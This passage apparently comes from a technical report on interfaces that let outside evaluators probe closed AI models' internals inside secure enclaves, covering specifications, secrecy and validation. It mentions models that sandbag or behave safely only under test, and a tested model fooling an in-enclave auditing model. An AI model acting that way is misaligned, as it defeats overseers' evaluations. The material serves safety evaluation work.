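Google also had more power over the system than the word "double-blind" suggests. It made the model, owned the cloud and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI couldn't fully inspect the proprietary model code. The operating system's source code was open, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds because that requires private signing keys. The arrangement probably gave good protection against test questions ending up in training data by accident, but it gave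 less protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them.

### The trial that measured a model's internals

Pour Demain's trial came closest to an instrumentation interface. It attached vllm-lens, the UK AI Security Institute's interpretability library, to GLM-5.1 inside an enclave. The weights were public, so the trial tested whether the tools would run at a reasonable speed, not whether they would keep weights secret.

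McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time. Enclaves usually add much less. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Larger models have lower overhead because encryption mainly slows communication between the processor and the GPU, and a larger model does more computing for each message.

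The interpretability tools greatly increased the number of messages between the processor and the GPU. A GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the processor to generate one token. Normally, a technique called CUDA Graphs records the sequence once, and the GPU replays it after a single instruction. The library measures activations through hooks, small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. A replayed recording skips the Python code, so the library has to turn CUDA Graphs off. The processor then sends every instruction separately over the encrypted link.

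| Setup | Without enclave | With enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs on, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM-5.1: 6.7%) |
| CUDA Graphs off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM-5.1: 33.4%) |

The post labels the percentages in brackets as GLM-5.1's, so the timings in seconds appear to come from a different model. The hooks themselves added little overhead, because turning off CUDA Graphs produced most of it even without hooks.

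Tinfoil, which sells the platform, published these figures, and the headline percentage understates how much instrumentation slows the model. It compares runs with and without an enclave, both with CUDA Graphs turned off, and turning them off alone makes the model about 3.6 times slower. The full setup, with hooks and an enclave, took 4.9 times as long as ordinary serving without either. That would be expensive for a product with millions of users but acceptable for many evaluations, where an hour of computing would become about five.

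McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that the software could avoid some of the slowdown by turning off CUDA Graphs only for the layers with hooks and replaying the others as usual. An evaluator who needed only layer 50 of the example model's 80 layers would then avoid most of the extra messages. Nobody had tested this when they wrote the post. *vLLM-Lens* reports running the library on models with up to a trillion parameters, so model size alone is unlikely to be an obstacle.

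### How evaluators keep their tests secret

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a provider that knew the tests could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only during them. Tests can also leak by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark data.

Prompts are easier to protect. The evaluator encrypts them for the enclave, so the provider never sees them in readable form. The software inside the enclave must not store the prompts or send them anywhere, which is why the uninspected parts of Gemini's code mattered.

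Hiding the method is harder because the provider reviews the evaluator's code before it runs. The approved-function lists described in the last section let an evaluator redact parts of the code. A simpler option is to keep the secret parts in the data. For a linear probe, the code only has the enclave compute w·x + b at a certain layer, and the evaluator can encrypt the 8,193 numbers in w and b along with the prompts. The provider then learns that the evaluator is using a linear probe, but not whether it detects deception or test awareness.

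This secrecy also removes one of the provider's protections. A reviewer who can't see w can't tell a real probe from one of the 8,192 that an evaluator would need to reconstruct a full activation. The enclave's software would have to enforce the limit by counting the different probes submitted, without revealing their contents. A limit of 20 works whatever the probes contain.

An operator may also be able to see how long a job runs and how much data goes in and out, which could reveal the number and length of the prompts. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn of a similar risk to the provider, because the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal proprietary details of a model. Padding every request to the same size would hide some of these patterns but require extra computing.

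Secrecy also makes problems harder to fix. If an evaluator reports that a model gave dangerous advice in 3 of 1,000 conversations, the provider will want to see those three. The evaluator can release their prompts and use new ones in the next test, but the provider may then train on the released prompts.

### An auditor inside the enclave

Strict limits on what leaves the enclave keep evaluators from reading the raw evidence, but another language model inside the enclave could read it for them. Both sides would agree on the auditing model, its instructions and the form of its answer. The model could read every transcript and examine raw activations with the interface's tools, and only its findings would leave the enclave.

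Suppose a deception probe gives high scores to 40 of 1,000 conversations. An evaluator outside the enclave might learn only that count. An auditing model inside the enclave could read the 40 conversations and report that 31 contained false statements and the other 9 only used double negatives. This would help evaluators identify the kind of false alarms that made the probes in the sandbagging game hard to interpret.

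The form of the answer determines how much information can leak. A yes-or-no finding conveys one bit, while a 300-word report can carry about 850 bytes (roughly 400 tokens at 17 bits each). Sixteen yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal the model's width, so the provider should be able to reject questions as well as limit the length of answers.

The disadvantage is that the people who rely on the findings cannot check them. In the AuditBench experiments, AI agents often failed to use good evidence from activations, and an auditing model could make the same mistakes without anyone noticing. A provider that disputed a finding could submit more evidence to the enclave and ask for a second assessment. The evaluator could also request short excerpts from a few randomly chosen cases.

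An auditing model can also be deceived. If it is an open-weight model, both sides can inspect it, but the provider can also try different text on its own copy until it finds some that reliably produces a favourable report. The model under test might also generate such text. A closed auditing model would be harder to practise on, but at least one side would have to trust it without having examined it. If several auditing models from different developers voted on each finding, an attacker would have to fool most of them with the same text.

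## What must a specification say?

Wherever the analysis runs, the provider and the evaluator have to agree on what each request means. "The average deception score at layer 50" could refer to several numbers. Programmers often count from zero, so layer 50 could be the fifty-first layer. The average may or may not cover the provider's hidden instructions, and the model could be the original or a compressed version that customers use. A specification settles these questions in advance. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls for a standardised interface. Existing software for open-weight models already supplies many of the parts.

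### NNsight and NDIF

NNsight, an extension of the programming library PyTorch, comes closest to a general language for such requests. It relies on an "intervention graph" (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). A model's run is a graph of operations that take in values and produce new ones. The researcher's experiment is a second, smaller graph, connected to the first by getters, which copy values from the run into the experiment, and setters, which put values from the experiment back into the run. When the run ends, the researcher receives the values they marked with ".save()".

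In one example, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the". They set three activations in one layer's perceptron to 10 at the last token and saved the output. The model then continued with "lie".

NNsight records the researcher's operations as a graph before running them, and can check that tables of numbers have compatible sizes. If the researcher adds "remote=True", NNsight sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large models loaded and runs experiments from many users on the same copy. The graph that combines an experiment with the model's own computation must not contain loops. For example, an experiment cannot use a value from layer 60 to change layer 20 in the same run, because layer 60 depends on layer 20.

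Users can do almost anything they could do with the model on their own computer, including computing gradients and updating weights. The designers wanted to help academics study open-weight models too large for most laboratories to run, and weren't trying to keep weights secret. Of the interpretability papers they surveyed from February 2023 onwards, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard exam, although much better open models existed.

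Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, expects the same standards to support safety audits and closed models later. The analysis runs on the server, so users need to download very little. The service could limit downloads so tightly that stealing a large model would take all users' combined allowance for months or years. That limit was a plan for closed models, but NDIF's first task was to serve open ones.

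### Narrower interfaces

The vllm-lens library from Pour Demain's trial offers fewer operations but runs much faster. A request is an ordinary prompt with extra settings, such as one to return the residual stream or one to add a steering vector. The library's hooks read or change the activations, and the user gets the raw numbers back along with the text. *vLLM-Lens* acknowledges that users who want other kinds of measurement have to edit the source code.

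The underlying serving software, vLLM, combines prompts from many requests into one batch, so the library has to track which tokens belong to which request. In a shared interface to a closed model, a tracking error could send one evaluator's data to another.

*vLLM Hook*, a similar plugin from IBM, separates the "workers" that collect internal states from the "analyzers" that process them. This division would suit a closed model, because the provider could release only the analyzers' output.

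Companies built two other interfaces. In 2021 Anthropic described Garcon, an internal tool that let its researchers connect to a server running a large model and attach code at named points inside the model. Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as the first hosted interpretability API. Ember mainly let users read or change the strengths of sparse-autoencoder features. In one demonstration, a classifier based on three features judged the sentiment of financial texts with 75% accuracy.

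| Interface | What users may request | What comes back | Built to keep weights secret? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight with NDIF | Nearly any PyTorch operation on the model's internals | Any value the user saves | No | In use for open-weight models and still under development |
| vllm-lens | Residual-stream readings and steering | Text and raw activations | No | Free software; its developers plan a Garcon-style interface |
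| vLLM Hook | Monitoring or steering through configurable workers | Saved states or an analyzer's result | No | Free software that accepts contributions |
| Garcon | Code attached at named points | Whatever the code recorded | No, the users were Anthropic's own staff | Internal tool, mainly of historical interest |
| Ember | Reading and steering features of two Llama models | Feature strengths and text | No | Became a general interpretability platform by April 2025 |

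### A sample request

No existing standard defines a request for a probe score on a closed model, so the request below is an illustration that uses the invented 70-billion-parameter model. The evaluator has already sent 1,000 encrypted prompts to an enclave, along with labelled examples that the interface used to train a deception probe.

```json
{
  "spec": "0.1",
  "model": "example-70b-2026-11-int8",
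  "system_prompt": "deployed",
  "prompts": "set-a",
  "sampling": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 500},
  "operation": "probe_score",
  "probe": "deception-a",
  "point": "residual-6-of-10",
  "tokens": "answer",
  "per_prompt": "max_of_10_token_mean",
  "across_prompts": "histogram",
  "edges": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7]
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| spec | The version of the specification that defines all the other fields |
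| model | The exact version to run, here one with weights compressed to 8 bits |
| system_prompt | Whether to add the provider's hidden instructions, as in the public product |
| prompts | The name of the encrypted set |
| sampling | Always choose the likeliest token, and stop after 500 |
| operation | One entry from the list of permitted operations |
| probe | The name of the trained probe, whose weights stay in the enclave |
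| point | The sixth of ten agreed depths, which in this model is after layer 50 |
| tokens | Score only the model's answer |
| per_prompt | Average the scores over every ten consecutive tokens and keep the highest average |
| across_prompts | Count how many prompts fall into each range of scores |
| edges | The boundaries of the ranges: below 1, from 1 to 2, and so on up to 7 and above |

The response might look like this, with the two long codes shortened:

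```json
{
  "status": "ok",
  "model_hash": "7be2...c9",
  "prompts_scored": 1000,
  "counts": [12, 431, 402, 103, 18, 3, 5, 26],
  "egress_bytes": 512,
  "budget_left": 24999488,
  "signature": "e10a...4f"
}
```

The `status` field shows that the request succeeded. The `model_hash` field is the fingerprint of the weights that the enclave loaded, and `signature` lets anyone check that the response came from that enclave. The `prompts_scored` field matters because a safety filter might have blocked some prompts before they reached the model. If it had blocked the 40 most dangerous prompts, the results for the other 960 could look reassuring.

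"Counts" contains the result. Most answers score between 1 and 3, but 26 score 7 or more and only 8 score between 5 and 7. The separate high-scoring group deserves a closer look, whether the probe is reacting to deception or to something else. The remaining two fields show how much of the evaluator's data allowance the response used and how much is left.

### Measurement points and tokens

Names for measurement points must work across architectures. In the example model, an evaluator could read the residual stream between a layer's attention part and its perceptron, or after both. Some models run the two parts in parallel on the same input, so they have no state in between. A standard could require the reading after each layer and make the others optional.

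Common names are feasible across models, at least open ones. The toolkit in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) extracts the output of any layer from 16 vision-language models and more than 30 variants, and users configure it the same way for all of them.

For a closed model, the names may disclose the architecture. A provider could hide the number of layers by accepting depths as percentages and limiting which percentages evaluators can request. If evaluators could request any percentage, they would see the example model's scores change every 1.25% and could infer that it has 80 layers. The sample request avoids this by offering only ten depths.

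Models with experts, also known as mixture-of-experts models, are harder to cover. In such a model, the perceptron's contribution to the residual stream is

m = Σₑ gₑmₑ,

where mₑ is the output of expert e, gₑ is the weight that the router gives it, and the sum covers only the experts chosen for that token. "The output of expert 12" could mean m₁₂ or g₁₂m₁₂. If the weight is 0.2, the two differ by a factor of five. Averages are ambiguous too. Suppose one of the numbers in this output is 10 on the 3% of tokens that reach the expert. Its average is 10 over those tokens but 0.3 over all tokens if the software records a zero for the rest.

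Experts are numbered arbitrarily, because swapping two experts and their router entries does not change the model's behaviour. If a provider renumbers them in a new version, evaluators can no longer compare routing counts between versions. The specification must therefore require providers to keep the same numbering across versions.

Token positions need definitions because chat software adds markers around each message. "The last token of the prompt" might be the user's final word or the marker that opens the model's turn. The first token often causes trouble because many models produce unusually large activations there. If a probe gives that token a score of 60 and the other 499 tokens 0.5 each, the mean is 0.62 with the first token and 0.5 without it. Evaluators may not know how the model divides text into tokens, so they should be able to mark a passage by character position. The standard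 would then define how to treat a token that lies partly outside the passage.

Aggregation rules must also specify the order of averaging. If one prompt has 100 tokens that all score 1 and another has 900 tokens that all score 0, the average over all tokens is 0.1, but the average of the two prompts' averages is 0.5.

### Precision and compressed models

Differences in arithmetic can produce wrong results that look plausible. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If software uses this format to add up 500 scores of 1, the total reaches 256 and stays there, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. The software then reports a mean of 0.51 instead of 1. A specification can prevent this by requiring 32-bit numbers for all sums.

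Compression, or quantisation, creates further ambiguity. Many providers serve weights with 8 or 4 bits each to save memory, and some systems round activations as well. They store an activation x as a whole number q and a shared scale s, so that

x ≈ s·q.

A specification must state which value the interface returns for a quantized activation. With a scale of 0.05, an activation of 1.23 is quantized to q = 25, which represents 1.25. An interface could return 1.23, 1.25 or 25, but 25 is useless without the scale.

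The specification also has to identify which version of the model the interface runs. A probe trained on the 16-bit original may give different scores on an 8-bit copy, so a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers on the original might flag more on the copy. If customers use the 8-bit copy, the evaluator should train and test the probe on it. The model's name in the sample request therefore includes "int8".

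Even identical requests can give slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of additions, which can change with the number of other prompts in the batch. These differences are usually negligible, but a mixture-of-experts model can magnify them. If two experts' router scores differ by only 0.0001, rounding can change which one receives the token, and the two may produce very different outputs. Some serving systems also limit how many tokens each expert can process at once, so another customer's prompts can affect the result. An interface could run each evaluation in separate batches, though this would be slower. Otherwise, the specification should state how far repeated results may differ, so that a conformance test can check it.

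### The system prompt

The same weights can behave differently under different hidden instructions. If a provider's system prompt tells the model to refuse questions about pathogens, an evaluator needs to run the model with that prompt to test the product people use, and without it to see how the model would otherwise behave. The specification's system prompt field should accept at least "deployed" and "none", so that the evaluator can compare the two.

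If a provider wants to keep its system prompt secret, the interface can still publish a fingerprint of the text, which would show whether the prompt changed between two tests. The interface should also exclude the prompt's tokens from any signal that could disclose them, such as raw activations.

### Errors, costs and logs

Helpful error messages can reveal what the rest of the interface hides. If an evaluator submits a probe with 4,096 numbers, ordinary software might reply that it expected 8,192, which is the model's width. Even a "no such layer" error could let an evaluator find the exact number of layers in any model with up to 128 of them in about seven requests, by asking about layer 64 and then halving the remaining range each time. The sample request names a probe trained inside the interface partly because an evaluator who uploads a probe's weights has to know the width.

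If analyses are programmable, an evaluator could write code that fails on purpose whenever a particular weight is positive, so each error or success would disclose one bit. The interface should check requests against the published specification before it runs the model. For failures during the run, it should give the same reply after the same delay and charge as much as for a successful response.

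The amount deducted from an evaluator's allowance for a response should not depend on what the response contains. In the example, the interface pads every response to 512 bytes and deducts all 512, although eight counts that add up to 1,000 can convey less than 58 bits. The evaluator starts with 25 MB, enough for about 48,800 such responses. "Budget_left" shows only what remains of this evaluator's allowance. If it showed what remained of the model's overall budget, evaluators could see when others were running tests.

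A log must record who made each request, which version of the model and specification it used, and what it cost. It can store a hash of each prompt instead of the readable text, but an ordinary hash would not fully protect the prompts, because a provider that suspected a particular question could hash it and look for a match. A hash that also depends on a secret key held by the evaluator prevents the provider from checking guesses this way, and the evaluator can reveal the key later if the two sides disagree about what was tested.

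### Fixed menus or programmable graphs?

The operation in the sample request, "probe_score", comes from a menu of a few operations that both sides have agreed on. Menus make results easier to compare, because evaluators who choose the same operation run the same calculation. But a menu includes only operations that somebody foresaw a need for. The operations in Pour Demain's proposal, for example, do not include fine-tuning, which was the most effective technique in the sandbagging and unlearning experiments.

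With an intervention graph, evaluators could build an operation such as "probe_score" themselves. They would get the residual stream at the chosen point, multiply it by the probe's weights, average over ten tokens, take the maximum, count the prompts in each score range and save the counts. Because the graph has no loops, software can work out before running it how large each saved value will be and whether it depends on enough prompts.

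NNsight covers 217 basic PyTorch operations, and an interface to a closed model could permit a small fraction of them. It would have to exclude those that read or update the weights. Even then, an evaluator could combine individually harmless operations to recover weights. Multiplication and addition are enough to compute the two sums from which least squares recovers a linear map. An evaluator could do that calculation inside the graph and save only a few of the map's weights at a time, so that each result looked small. The interface would therefore still need a limit on total output and somebody to review unusual graphs. Graphs can also be hard to debug. The vllm-lens developers had this problem with NNsight's approach, even with open models whose internals they could examine freely.

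The two designs can work together if each menu entry is a published graph. An evaluator who needs a new analysis would submit a graph, both sides would review it once, and it would be added to the menu for everyone to use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed their graphs so that people could store, share and rerun experiments, which would make this easier.

### Writing code before access begins

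Evaluators often have very little time with a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators need working code before their access begins, so they need something to test it on.

Trask and colleagues describe a system in which either side can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to download. They add that if both sides use a standard API, naming it can replace the mock. That works for sending prompts and reading answers, but no such standard exists yet for internal measurements.

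A mock of a closed model's internals can reveal what the provider wants to hide. NNsight's local size check works only if the researcher's computer has the size of every table in the model, and those sizes reveal the architecture. Trask and colleagues list software that masks the architecture among their next steps. Until it exists, a provider could publish a small mock with random weights and a different width, and evaluators would have to write code that works at any width.

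An open-weight model behind the same interface would be a better practice target because its scores would be meaningful. An evaluator could develop the whole analysis on an open Llama model, confirm that the probe detects known lies, and then send the same request to the closed model, changing only the "model" and "probe" fields. The boundaries in "edges" might still be wrong, because probe scores can have a different scale on each model. If every answer scored above 7, the histogram would be useless. The specification could avoid this by requiring scores to be scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a public set of neutral prompts.

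### How existing access standards fit in

Most attempts to standardise access focus on how much an evaluator may see. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or cases where the release decision depends on the result. They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

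Hurel and colleagues adopt these levels in their report for RUSI, which draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They also list "data points", such as logits, activations and system prompts, under each type of access. But the two reports do not define the levels identically.

| What the evaluator gets | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | AL2 | AL2 |
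| Some activations | AL2 | AL2 |
| All activations and gradients | AL3 | AL3 |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | AL2 | AL2 |
| Direct access to the weights | Not on the list | AL3 |
| A probe score averaged over many prompts | Not on the list | Not on the list |

Whether AL3 includes the weights affects whether an instrumentation interface can provide it. Charnock and colleagues note that an API can reduce the risks of white-box access because the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a sufficiently broad interface could provide AL3 access. Under Hurel and colleagues' definition it could not, because AL3 includes the weights. The levels also combine access with information, so a provider that offered every signal in the interface but almost no documentation would not fit any of the three levels.

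RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix rates six types of access against seven risks, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that remains active after an evaluation ends. The ratings help a provider decide which safeguards it needs for each type, such as reading a model's internals. But a single rating for reading internals cannot describe the risk of every request, because the requests vary greatly in size. In the invented evaluation of 500,000 tokens, raw activations from every layer take up 655 GB, while the histogram in the sample response takes up a few bytes. Hurel and colleagues call for more harmonised language and access tiers, and a list of defined signals would let them rate each signal separately.

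AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, is more general. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the European code explains concretely when each method of access is necessary.

None of these documents specifies the fields and formats of signals. A provider could truthfully promise AL2 access and then return activations from an unnamed layer of a compressed model, averaged in a way the evaluator cannot reproduce. Evaluators would learn more from the levels if providers attached a list of the operations, measurement points and model versions they offer. An evaluator could then check whether the planned tests are possible before signing an agreement.

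## How can an interface be validated?

In the sample response, 26 of 1,000 answers got a deception score of 7 or more. That result could mislead the evaluator even if both sides followed the specification. The enclave might have run a different model from the one customers use, the software might have read the wrong numbers, or the probe might react to something other than deception. The provider also needs to know that the responses reveal no more about the model than the limits allow. Each problem needs its own test, because an interface can pass one test and fail the others.

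| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Is this the right model? | Check the hash of the weights, then compare the tested model with the answers customers get |
| Are the numbers correct? | Send the same requests to an open-weight model through the interface and directly |
| Do they mean what they are said to mean? | Plant known behaviours in some models, leave others clean, and count hits and false alarms |
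| Does the leak stay within its limit? | Pay an independent team to reconstruct a secret reference model |

### Is this the right model?

Before testing starts, the provider can publish a commitment to the weights, in the simplest case a hash of the file. Attestation then shows whether the enclave loaded that file. But as Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample*, a commitment identifies particular weights, not a marketing name. A provider could commit to one model and sell another under the same name. Substitution matters for safety research because a low harmfulness score from a substitute may understate the risk of the model named in the results, according to *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study of unofficial resellers.

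Compression complicates the check, because an 8-bit copy has a different hash from the 16-bit original. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave make the compressed copy and sign a statement linking the two hashes. This proves that the copy was made from the original, but not that it behaves the same way.

Checking which model customers use is harder. Comparing hashes works only if the provider also serves customers from enclaves. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights are several terabytes. Evaluators therefore need a way to check whether answers from ordinary servers come from the tested model.

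*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The tester runs the advertised model on each answer and measures how surprising the answer is:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²),

where sₜ is the negative log-probability of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance that the advertised model predicts for it. Honest providers also produce unusual scores if they change the temperature (the setting for randomness) or penalise repetition, but these choices tend to shift all the scores together. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores come closest to cancelling out, and then counts the answers that still have a z above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more of them than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

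The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. The table shows how often the test detected substitutes for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 answers of up to 400 tokens each.

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
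| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same substitute from two sources, so detection depends on both the model and how a company serves it. An older release of the same size was the hardest to detect, which is a problem for an evaluator checking whether customers get the version that passed the tests.

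The test needs the advertised model's weights, which the enclave has but an outside evaluator of a closed model doesn't. An evaluator could collect answers through ordinary customer accounts, send them to the enclave and get back a count of those with a z above 3. A provider that recognised the evaluator could route its requests to the approved model, so the accounts should look ordinary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a similar check for models that a company uses only internally, in which an auditor sends queries from an employee's account.

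Comparing activations is much faster. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the server multiplies each activation a by a random table P with only a few rows and stores the short result, f = Pa, as a fingerprint. A verifier with the weights runs the same text, computes its own fingerprint f̂ and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. This distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after two tokens. Comparing the sampled tokens, with the same random seed on both sides, took up to 300 tokens to reach the same AUC. *TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier scheme, keeps 128 numbers for every 32 tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues report that it misses changes as small as compression because it uses one threshold for all models.

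A matching fingerprint shows only that the text and the activations are consistent. A dishonest provider could write the answer with a cheap model, run the large, approved model on the finished text and send the resulting fingerprint. The provider would have no financial reason to do this, because it would still have to pay for the large model, but it might do it to hide how the product behaves.

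*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software-based method available to users reliably catches a determined provider, and describes trusted hardware as the strongest option. Cryptographic proofs are an alternative that requires neither trusted hardware nor a verifier who has the weights. Lim and Yong divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 chunks, committed to the values at every boundary and proved the computation in five chunks, three of them chosen at random. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to check. If exactly one of the 161 chunks open to random selection was wrong, the check would have a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of finding it. Reaching 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. The proof applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In a test on ordinary text, such a version chose the same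 next token as the usual one only about 85% of the time.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the second problem by proving statements about the arithmetic that servers actually use. However, its default thresholds are so loose that a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters already took 450 seconds on a GPU.

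At least one developer, Anthropic, is building such checks for its own use. An October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that runs on production traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. The update gives no error rates, and outsiders cannot yet use the prototype to check which model answered them.

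### Are the numbers correct?

An open-weight model makes a good reference because the evaluator can measure it directly. The evaluator sends a request through the interface, repeats the measurement on a separate copy and computes the relative error,

r = ‖a − a′‖ / ‖a′‖,

where a is the activation from the interface and a′ the direct reading.

In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) describes a mistake that this comparison catches. The serving software vLLM postpones one addition in Llama-type models, so each layer returns two tables of numbers that must be added to get the residual stream. A simple hook takes only the first table, which contains the perceptron's output. This table has the right shape and looks plausible, but its relative error is around 1. The software passed Khatri's test, which runs tiny Llama and GPT-2 models with random weights in both vLLM and a second program and requires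 a relative error of at most 0.001 at the first and last layers.

Such a strict tolerance works because the test uses 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, rounding a single number can change it by up to 0.4%, so even systems that work correctly would fail the test. Differences in hardware, software and batch size add to the variation, and several groups have measured how much.

| What varied | Effect |
|---|---|
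| Nothing: same GPU type, software, compression, division of work between GPUs and batch size | Identical to the last bit, except with a few compression routines |
| Major version of the mathematical library | 1% to 5% change in activations |
| GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, for a reasoning model in bfloat16 | Standard deviation of 9 percentage points in accuracy and about 9,200 tokens in answer length |
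| The same, for an ordinary chat model in bfloat16 | Standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points and about 210 tokens |
| The same, for either model in 32-bit arithmetic | Practically none |

The first two rows come from *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026). The others come from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested two 7-billion-parameter models on questions from a mathematics competition under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Both models always chose the most likely token, which many people expect to give the same answer every time.

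The large differences arise because errors build up over a long answer. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that point may differ. A conformance test should therefore give both systems the same finished text and compare the activations token by token, as Cankaya did when comparing different conditions. If each system generated its own answer, the test would mostly measure how soon the two answers diverged.

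Cankaya also shows that a test can require exact equality if the provider records the right details. Most of these details, such as the GPU type and software version, stay the same between requests, and the batch size adds only one number to each record. A provider may not want to disclose all these details to the evaluator, but it could disclose them to the software that runs the comparison.

If exact equality isn't practical, the two sides have to decide how much variation to accept. They can run the reference model on every permitted type of GPU, with small and large batches, and set the tolerance just above the largest difference they find. But if they permit a wide range of systems, the tolerance could be loose enough to hide real faults. Karvonen and colleagues found that one honest implementation of a 30-billion-parameter model differed from the others about as much as a version with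 a compressed cache did. They left that implementation out of their main comparison. A tolerance wide enough to accept it would also have accepted the compressed cache.

The tolerance should also depend on the signal. If an activation has length 100 and a probe's weights have length 0.1, a 5% error in the activation can change the score by up to 0.5. An error in a random direction would typically change it by only about 0.006, because the probe responds to only one direction in the 8,192-dimensional space. The evaluator should therefore measure the error in the final score as well as in the activation. For a histogram, the evaluator should count how many prompts move to a different bin.

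A tolerance is credible only if it rejects known mistakes. Testers can deliberately read the layer before the right one, leave out the first token, average in the wrong order or load an 8-bit copy of the model. If any of these passes, the tolerance is too loose or the test prompts are too easy.

Interventions need their own tests. Each time *nnterp* (2025), a tool for working with open models, loads a model, it checks that activations have the expected shapes, attention weights add up to 1 and interventions change the output. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used similar pass-or-fail checks before its experiments. Replacing activations changed a logit by 30.6 in a Qwen model and 25.7 in a Llama model, so the replacement clearly took effect. A third model passed its checks even though the test prompt never made it produce the markers around its reasoning, which left one assumption unconfirmed.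 Test prompts therefore have to trigger every part of the format that evaluators will later measure.

The reference model must also share the features of the closed model that affect how the interface software works. A test on a Llama model without experts can't show whether the interface counts expert routing correctly. A provider could choose several open models that together cover its own model's features, although the choice might reveal those features. A standard set of reference models for all providers would avoid this.

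Some checks work on the closed model without a direct reading of its internals. The mean over 100 prompts should equal the average of the means over each set of 50, apart from rounding. Steering with a strength of zero should leave the output unchanged. Repeating a request should give the same result within the stated tolerance. These checks catch many programming errors, but an interface that consistently read the wrong layer would pass all of them.

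### Do the numbers mean what they are said to mean?

A deception score may be computed correctly and still have little to do with deception. To find out whether it measures deception, researchers need models in which they have planted known behaviours. The auditing games did this with sandbagging, secret-keeping and other behaviours. Validating an interface requires the same experiment, except that the testers get only the signals the interface returns after averaging, rounding and added noise.

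The clean models are as important as the altered ones. A clean model should go through the same amount of extra training, but on harmless data, because a probe might otherwise detect the extra training instead of the alteration. Some clean models should also have harmless quirks, such as the double negatives that fooled the deception probes. One team should prepare the models, and another should test them without knowing which ones were altered. The testers should choose their threshold before they see the results.

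Small experiments leave a lot of uncertainty. If a test catches 19 of 20 altered models, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. If it flags none of 30 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms. Testing thousands of conversations is much easier, but conversations with one model cannot show how the signal varies between models.

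Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe detects 95% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million conversations, the probe would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 1%, would be correct.

In general, if π is the share of deceptive cases, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

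πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

| Share of cases that are deceptive | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
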